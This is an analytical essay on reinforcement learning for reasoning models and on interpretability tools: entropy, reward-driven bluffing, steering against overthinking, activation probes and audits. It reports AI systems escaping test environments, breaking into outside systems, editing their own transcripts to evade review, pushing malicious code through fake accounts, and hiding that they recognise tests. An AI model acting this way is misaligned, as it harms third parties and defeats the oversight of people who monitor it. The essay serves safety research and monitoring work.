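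Later work casts doubt on entropy as the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers improved performance by deliberately lowering entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen2.5-3B. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but did not reach the best accuracy. A fall in entropy can mean that the model has stopped making errors or that it has lost alternative correct solutions, and average entropy alone cannot distinguish the two.

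The original fit is also less surprising than it looks. Accuracy rises quickly and levels off while entropy falls quickly and levels off, so a curve with two free constants has a good chance of relating them. The fit can't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the gains come solely from the drop in entropy, but it is still useful for forecasting runs that use the same recipe. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a more practical reason to monitor entropy. Models whose entropy collapsed further were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

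### Two stages of reinforcement learning

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to explain why some groups find that RLVR reduces a model's coverage and others find that it extends it. They analysed a model that chooses a single token v, which has a score z(v) and a probability π(v). If A(v) is the advantage of token v, meaning how much better than average it does, and η is the learning rate, one update changes the score on average by:

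Δz(v) = η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − sum of π(u) × A(u) over the other tokens u]

When the advantages average to zero, this simplifies to η × π(v) × A(v). A token's score therefore moves in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. Suppose the token selects one of three methods:

| Method | Chosen | Succeeds | Advantage | Change in score, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 60% | +0.242 | +0.121 |
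| Bad | 49% | 10% | −0.258 | −0.126 |
| Best | 1% | 90% | +0.542 | +0.005 |

The best method has by far the largest advantage, but the usual method's score rises about 22 times as fast. If the model later chooses the usual method 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the usual method is barely better than average, and its score rises by 0.002 while the best method's rises by 0.003. Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration. They predict that coverage may shrink early and expand if training continues for long enough.

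The second stage requires the model to keep sampling the best method. With 16 attempts per problem, a method with a 1% chance appears in only about 15% of the groups of attempts, and if its chance falls much lower during the first stage, it may never appear again. The derivation leaves out the usual limits on the size of each update. It also treats the scores on one problem as independent of those on other problems, although in a real network, training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on many others.

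The evidence so far does not fit well with the theory's prediction that losses come first and gains later. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, so training did extend coverage, but the model also stopped being able to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. A much longer run might still reach the theory's second stage, so this result counts more against the theory as a description of ordinary runs than against its mathematics.

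### When training teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) presents a theory with more precise predictions. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm the failure and give a reward r. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward b without a check, because tests cannot prove the program correct. The model can therefore bluff by answering "correct" on a buggy program, and it will always receive b.

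Let p be the chance that the model's counterexample works. An honest attempt then earns p × r on average, and GRPO reinforces whichever kind of answer earns more. Honesty should therefore survive when:

p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and r = 1, a bluff reward of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.17, which favours honesty, while a bluff reward of 0.8 gives 0.875, which favours bluffing. In the full version, correct programs also push the model towards answering "correct", which temporarily raises the threshold. The derivation assumes small updates and replaces each problem's influence on every other problem with an average.

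Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple rule in seven set-ups with small models, covering logic puzzles, code, and mathematics questions that the model could decline to answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided this collapse, because the model got better at finding valid certificates before bluffing became dominant.

To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but did not increase it as the model improved. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four runs with the checker recovered to at least 68% honesty, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Before running the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each checker run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering and that every lottery run would do worse. None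 of the three checker runs recovered, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

The theory also predicted that a very large reward for honest attempts would backfire. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

This is a better test than fitting a curve to finished runs, because some of the predictions were made before the results and the lottery isolates the proposed cause. Its main limitation for reasoning models is that the logic and code models gave their verdict at the start of the answer. A long trace could change p, or let the model find a bug before giving a verdict.

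### From training to trace to failure

A complete theory would explain how a reward shapes the trace and how the trace then leads to a failure. The links in that chain have very different support:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| An answer-only reward treats good and bad traces with the same answer alike | Proved from the definition |
| Reasoning training increases hallucination | Measured, with conflicting results |
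| Unstable updates and high entropy cause the increase | Conjectured |
| Models often continue after they could have answered correctly | Measured |
| Answer-only rewards cause this | Conjectured |
| Answer-only rewards make traces less faithful | Conjectured |
| Changing a written step can change the answer | Measured |
| Some problems require information to pass through the trace | Proved, if a complexity conjecture holds |

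Under answer-only training, a model that writes "36 + 59 = 94" but still gives the correct answer, 380, earns the same reward as a model that added correctly. Training would still discourage wrong sums on average if they usually led to wrong answers. This pressure should be weakest on steps that the answer does not depend on.

**Hallucination.** Li and Ng offer three theorems to explain why answer-only rewards might increase hallucination. In one, they find that if the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of each update is proportional to p × (1 − p). They conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small, but p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. The noise relative to the average update does become large, at √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1%. This makes learning slow and erratic on hard questions, but it doesn't follow that the model invents facts.

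Their second theorem is that the model has to keep its entropy high to find correct answers, which raises the risk of hallucination. The argument shows at most that exploration would be useful, not that training maintains it, but Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell close to zero during training. The third theorem is sound. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so it has no signal to change. This explains why training can fail to remove an error, but not why errors would increase.

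Their measurements are also mixed. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses on three tests, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

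The largest drop is in a distilled model, so reinforcement learning on that model cannot be the cause. OpenAI's reasoning model did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. These results, like the earlier comparisons on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, point to differences between training recipes.

Li and Ng's training experiment is more informative. They had a checker compare each sentence of the trace with reference documents. In otherwise successful traces, they reversed the update for sentences that contradicted the documents. This method did better on HaluEval-QA than training the same model on the same data by rewarding only its answers. So rewarding individual steps can reduce hallucination, but the comparison does not show that answer-only rewards increased it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also uses signals for individual steps, on the grounds that earlier methods largely overlook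 false statements inside the trace.

**Stopping.** An answer-only reward does not penalize extra tokens, so it does not directly train a model to stop once it has the right answer. The original form of GRPO also divides each trace's update by the trace's length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token trace receives a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token trace. This could be one reason wrong traces are typically longer than correct ones. To separate this effect from other causes, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without the division by length, then measure how often each version continues past a correct answer.

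**Faithfulness.** A reward that ignores the trace permits an unfaithful trace but does not require one. The maze experiments showed that small models can learn to solve problems while writing invalid steps. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found a related failure in models trained to act over several turns. The models' traces could turn into fixed templates that looked varied but did not respond to the input, even while entropy stayed stable. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce uninformative traces, but not how much the reward contributes to hint-hiding in large reasoning models. Those models may have learned to omit influences because human writing rarely lists them all.

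The expressivity theorems limit how irrelevant a trace can become. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, a model that solves it reliably at every input length has to use the tokens it writes to carry information between passes. People might not be able to read that information, since the proofs require only that the network can use it.

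## Evidence from practical use

Findings about a model's internals can be useful without a complete theory if they make models cheaper to run, more accurate or safer. The test is whether a tool built on them does better than a simpler method, such as changing the prompt, having another model read the trace, or ordinary fine-tuning.

### Steering against overthinking

Overthinking is the easiest target to measure, because every token a model doesn't write saves money. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, steered three reasoning models away from rechecking and changes of approach. They split traces at blank lines and sorted the pieces by keyword. Pieces that began with "wait" or contained phrases such as "let me check" counted as reflection, those with "alternatively" or "another approach" as transition, and the rest as execution. The steering vector was:

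S = (average activation at the breaks marking execution) − (average activation at the breaks marking reflection or transition)

During generation, they added S to the activations of one layer at every blank line. They compared this with a word penalty, which lowers the output scores of words such as "wait" without editing the activations. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per problem.

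| Model | Unmodified | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, most likely token | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, sampled | 79.9% (4,021) | 80.3% (3,218) | 81.6% (2,976) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampled | 89.7% (3,334) | 90.3% (2,831) | 91.3% (2,695) |
| QwQ-32B, sampled | 91.1% (3,650) | 92.1% (3,150) | 92.5% (3,160) |

The paper's headline gain of 11 percentage points comes from the first row, where the model always chose its most likely token. Ordinary sampling raised the same model's accuracy by 12.9 points without steering. Always choosing the most likely token can make a model recheck its work in a loop, and steering probably helps it stop. With sampling, SEAL gained only 1.4 to 1.7 points. In every row, the word penalty saved at least three quarters as many tokens as SEAL did.

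SEAL had a clearer advantage on programming problems, even though its vector came from mathematics. With sampling, it beat the word penalty by 4.0, 2.5 and 1.3 points on the three models. It also reduced rephrased doubts, which became more common under the word penalty. So acting on activations can have effects that acting on single words can't. But the method needs very little understanding of the mechanism. On MATH-500, a vector based only on how each piece began scored 78.0%, the same as one based on the full keyword rules.

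Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, looked for a cleaner direction. They collected questions on which a model ran past 16,000 tokens in all five attempts, and others that it always finished within 1,000. The difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1, gave a direction r. They then removed a share α of whatever lay along r, at every layer and position:

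h_new = h − α × (r·h) × r

Traces became shorter as α rose to 1.5 but longer again beyond that, and the model sometimes wrote endless zeros. Huang and colleagues attributed this to noise in r. Ten directions accounted for over 70% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers kept only the part of r within those ten. The table shows their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with average tokens in brackets. Dynasor, the early-stopping method, prompts the model for its answer every 32 tokens and stops once the model's confidence seems high.

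| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.5% (1,143) | 88.2% (3,824) | 50.0% (10,784) |
| Dynasor | 87.6% (732) | 88.2% (2,723) | 46.7% (9,864) |
| SEAL | 87.7% (829) | 87.8% (2,651) | 46.7% (9,394) |
| Manifold steering | 87.6% (440) | 88.4% (2,239) | 53.3% (8,457) |

The token savings are large, but the comparison favours the new method. Huang and colleagues chose α for this model based on its results on MATH-500, but ran the rival methods at their published settings. The AIME gain is one question out of 30. The researchers also cut every trace off at 16,384 tokens, so a method that shortens traces can raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

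The paper's explanation is less convincing than the savings. Since r has length 1, α = 1 removes the entire component along r, and α = 1.5 reverses that component at half its original size. The model may have become erratic because the intervention overshot. The noise should also be small. In the paper's formula, its expected squared length is the variance outside the ten directions multiplied by (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. With about 100 examples in each group, this is at most 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6% of the total variance.

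Keeping only part of r might help for a simpler reason. The researchers took the activation for long traces at the word "wait", deep inside the trace, and for short traces just before the trace began. The difference between the two activations therefore includes much that has nothing to do with overthinking, such as position in the text.

Later steering results are more modest. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reduced thinking tokens by 16.9% on average across three Qwen models and two benchmarks, but did not establish that accuracy on graduate-level science questions stayed within one percentage point. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a constant push away from overthinking can make a model stop too soon. Stopping at the commitment boundary saves a similar share of tokens and also requires only a probe.

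Developers can also shorten traces through training. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) penalizes segments of reasoning during training, without using activations. It saved tokens mainly on hard problems, whereas manifold steering saved the largest share on easy ones. Huang and colleagues did not compare manifold steering with training methods, which they consider expensive and complementary to steering. That comparison may be the most important one for a company that trains its own models.

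### Internal signals during training

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in a trace the same credit, although few steps change the outcome. Hu and colleagues describe early attempts to use attention patterns to decide which parts should get more credit. In a simple version, each sentence's credit would be the trace's score multiplied by a weight for that sentence. If the trace scored +1.7, a sentence that later text attends to heavily might get a weight of 2 and a credit of +3.4, while a routine sentence might get a weight of 0.5 and a credit of +0.85.

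Such a method could improve training even if attention is a poor guide to importance. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, the effects of blocking attention to a sentence agreed only weakly with the effects of resampling it. Uneven weights might still help simply by concentrating updates on fewer tokens. Shuffling the same weights among the sentences would test this. If training still improved by the same amount, the gain would not be due to the attention patterns.

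*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists over 200 papers on practical uses of interpretability, with sections on reasoning and on more efficient training. The length of the list is little evidence of practical gains. The section on reasoning, for example, includes Ward and colleagues' study of backtracking and Galichin and colleagues' study of SAE features, which both mainly try to explain a mechanism.

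Yin and colleagues' selection of safety data is a more concrete case. It required a probe that ranked the examples well, but not a correct account of which attention heads suppress refusal. A language model that read the traces might have picked many of the same examples.

If training rewards an internal signal, that signal may become less reliable, because the model can learn to change it without changing the behaviour the signal used to track.

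### Monitoring activations

The case for monitoring activations has strengthened as traces have become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

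A linear probe needs very little computation. The network has already computed the activations, so the probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to the billions the network performs. Having a second language model read every trace takes far more computation. False alarms are a bigger problem for a probe than the computation it needs, because serious misconduct is rare.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such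 as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare.

That search used text, but the same calculation applies to a probe. Suppose that 100 of 10 million transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a probe detects 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside 95 real ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. This could still be useful if a monitor that needs more compute then read the flagged transcripts. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the amount of work needed to check the alarms. The probe also needs to catch cases that a text scan would miss, since otherwise the developer could just use the scan.

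### Explaining incidents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and METR could not query the main model involved.

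OpenAI says that its current trace monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the simpler method would have been enough to catch the agents. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden ones.

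Henry sees the incident as a reason to read activations, while accepting that the tools are still at an early stage. The activations would have to be saved at the time to be useful here. Investigators who have only the text can recover activations by running it through the model again, but if the transcript had been altered, they would get the activations for the altered text.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident that month. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created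 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had noticed they were being tested. A transcript cannot easily settle this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Evidence from inside the model could help, and Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into such investigations.

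In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes that Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations seemed to stop it from treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could try to measure its behaviour again.

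A prompt probably could not have achieved the same result, because the model might still treat the situation as a test even if the prompt said it was real. Working with activations therefore had an advantage, but it did not require an explanation of how the model recognises tests. The result still needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

Anthropic has also used a more elaborate tool to look for thoughts that a model does not write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) paired a model that describes activations in words with one that rebuilds the activations from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases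 with other methods, such as varying the prompt. AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

The independent checks make this one of the more persuasive uses of internal evidence. But Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for describing activations in words did not help predict what caused behaviours that nobody had planted. Each description requires a language model to write text, so the method takes much more computation than a probe and is better suited to investigations than to constant monitoring.

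### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. Nanda says the researchers learned little at first, when they tried to improve how well SAEs reconstructed activations in an interpretable way, and more once they began testing what SAEs were useful for. SAEs helped them form hypotheses when they didn't know what to look for, but performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or controlling a concept they had already chosen.

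Other results fit this pattern. In AuditBench, an SAE helped an agent discover that a model was hostile to AI regulation, which the agent rarely found by chatting with the model. For steering, Chen and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Together, the results suggest that breaking activations down into thousands of features is often unnecessary when one known direction is enough. They don't count against using activations in general, since probes and steering vectors use them too.

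In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems with measurable results. A project starts from a long-term goal, such as making models believe they are not in a test. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should track progress towards the goal. They still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that can confirm what they think they have found. The post recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the trace, and designing new ones only when those fail.

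Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. Lindsey says that its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these produce behaviour. By December 2026, it was giving more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and to new ways of describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Nanda justifies the change largely by how well simple methods had done, while Lindsey puts more emphasis on new needs, such as explaining incidents and monitoring models whose traces reveal less.

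### The case for complete explanations

A proxy task can only test for a problem that someone has thought of. A complete account of a network could in principle show that it contains no mechanism for deception, including kinds that nobody anticipated. Nanda considers this too narrow a view of how interpretability can be useful, and recommends also using it to investigate suspicious behaviour and to steer models during tests. These uses are valuable, but they can't rule out deception in the way a complete account could.

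*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measurable tasks also distort which research survives. Methods that use a network's internals have to beat methods without the same overhead, and researchers will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps them understand the network. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance, giving the example of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

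Understanding how models work has also helped researchers build better ones later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that set a record.

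These examples are a good argument for basic research, but not specifically for complete explanations. Researchers understood one mechanism well enough to improve a design without understanding the whole network. Even a full description of a large model might not be the only one that fits, which is the problem of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of consistent explanations for a network with only six hidden neurons.

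For reasoning models, the practical case for the change of direction is strong. In a passage Henry quotes, Google DeepMind's team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those involving long chains of thought. A method that cannot yet explain one long trace won't soon prove that a model is free of deception. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides get something right, and that the pragmatic side is right to insist on testing against actual behaviour. Basic research can meet that demand without outperforming a simpler tool, for example by predicting errors that nobody has yet observed.

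### What a useful tool proves

How much a tool's success supports an explanation depends on how likely the tool would have been to fail if the explanation were false. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 50% chance of being right. If the tool would work 90% of the time when the explanation is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, a success raises that chance only to 53%. If the tool would work 20% of the time when the explanation is wrong, a success raises the chance to 82%.

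SEAL's token savings are like the first case, because a word penalty produces most of them. The reduction in rephrased doubts is stronger evidence that the vector affects something broader than a few words, since suppressing only "wait" increased them. Manifold steering also saves tokens, but it would do so whether the projection removes random noise or other differences between the two sets of examples. Researchers could find out which by computing r from many more examples, which would reduce random noise but not systematic differences.

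Correctly explaining why a vector works matters when conditions change. A vector that works by suppressing hesitant wording may fail on a model that expresses doubt differently, and a user who believes it controls overthinking will not expect the failure. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety.

A correct explanation can also have no practical advantage. Even if researchers worked out exactly how the shop's model adds 36 and 59, and why it sometimes gets 94, giving the model a calculator would prevent the mistake more easily than repairing the circuit. The explanation would still be true and might help to predict other mistakes, but it would show no advantage on a benchmark that counted only correct totals.
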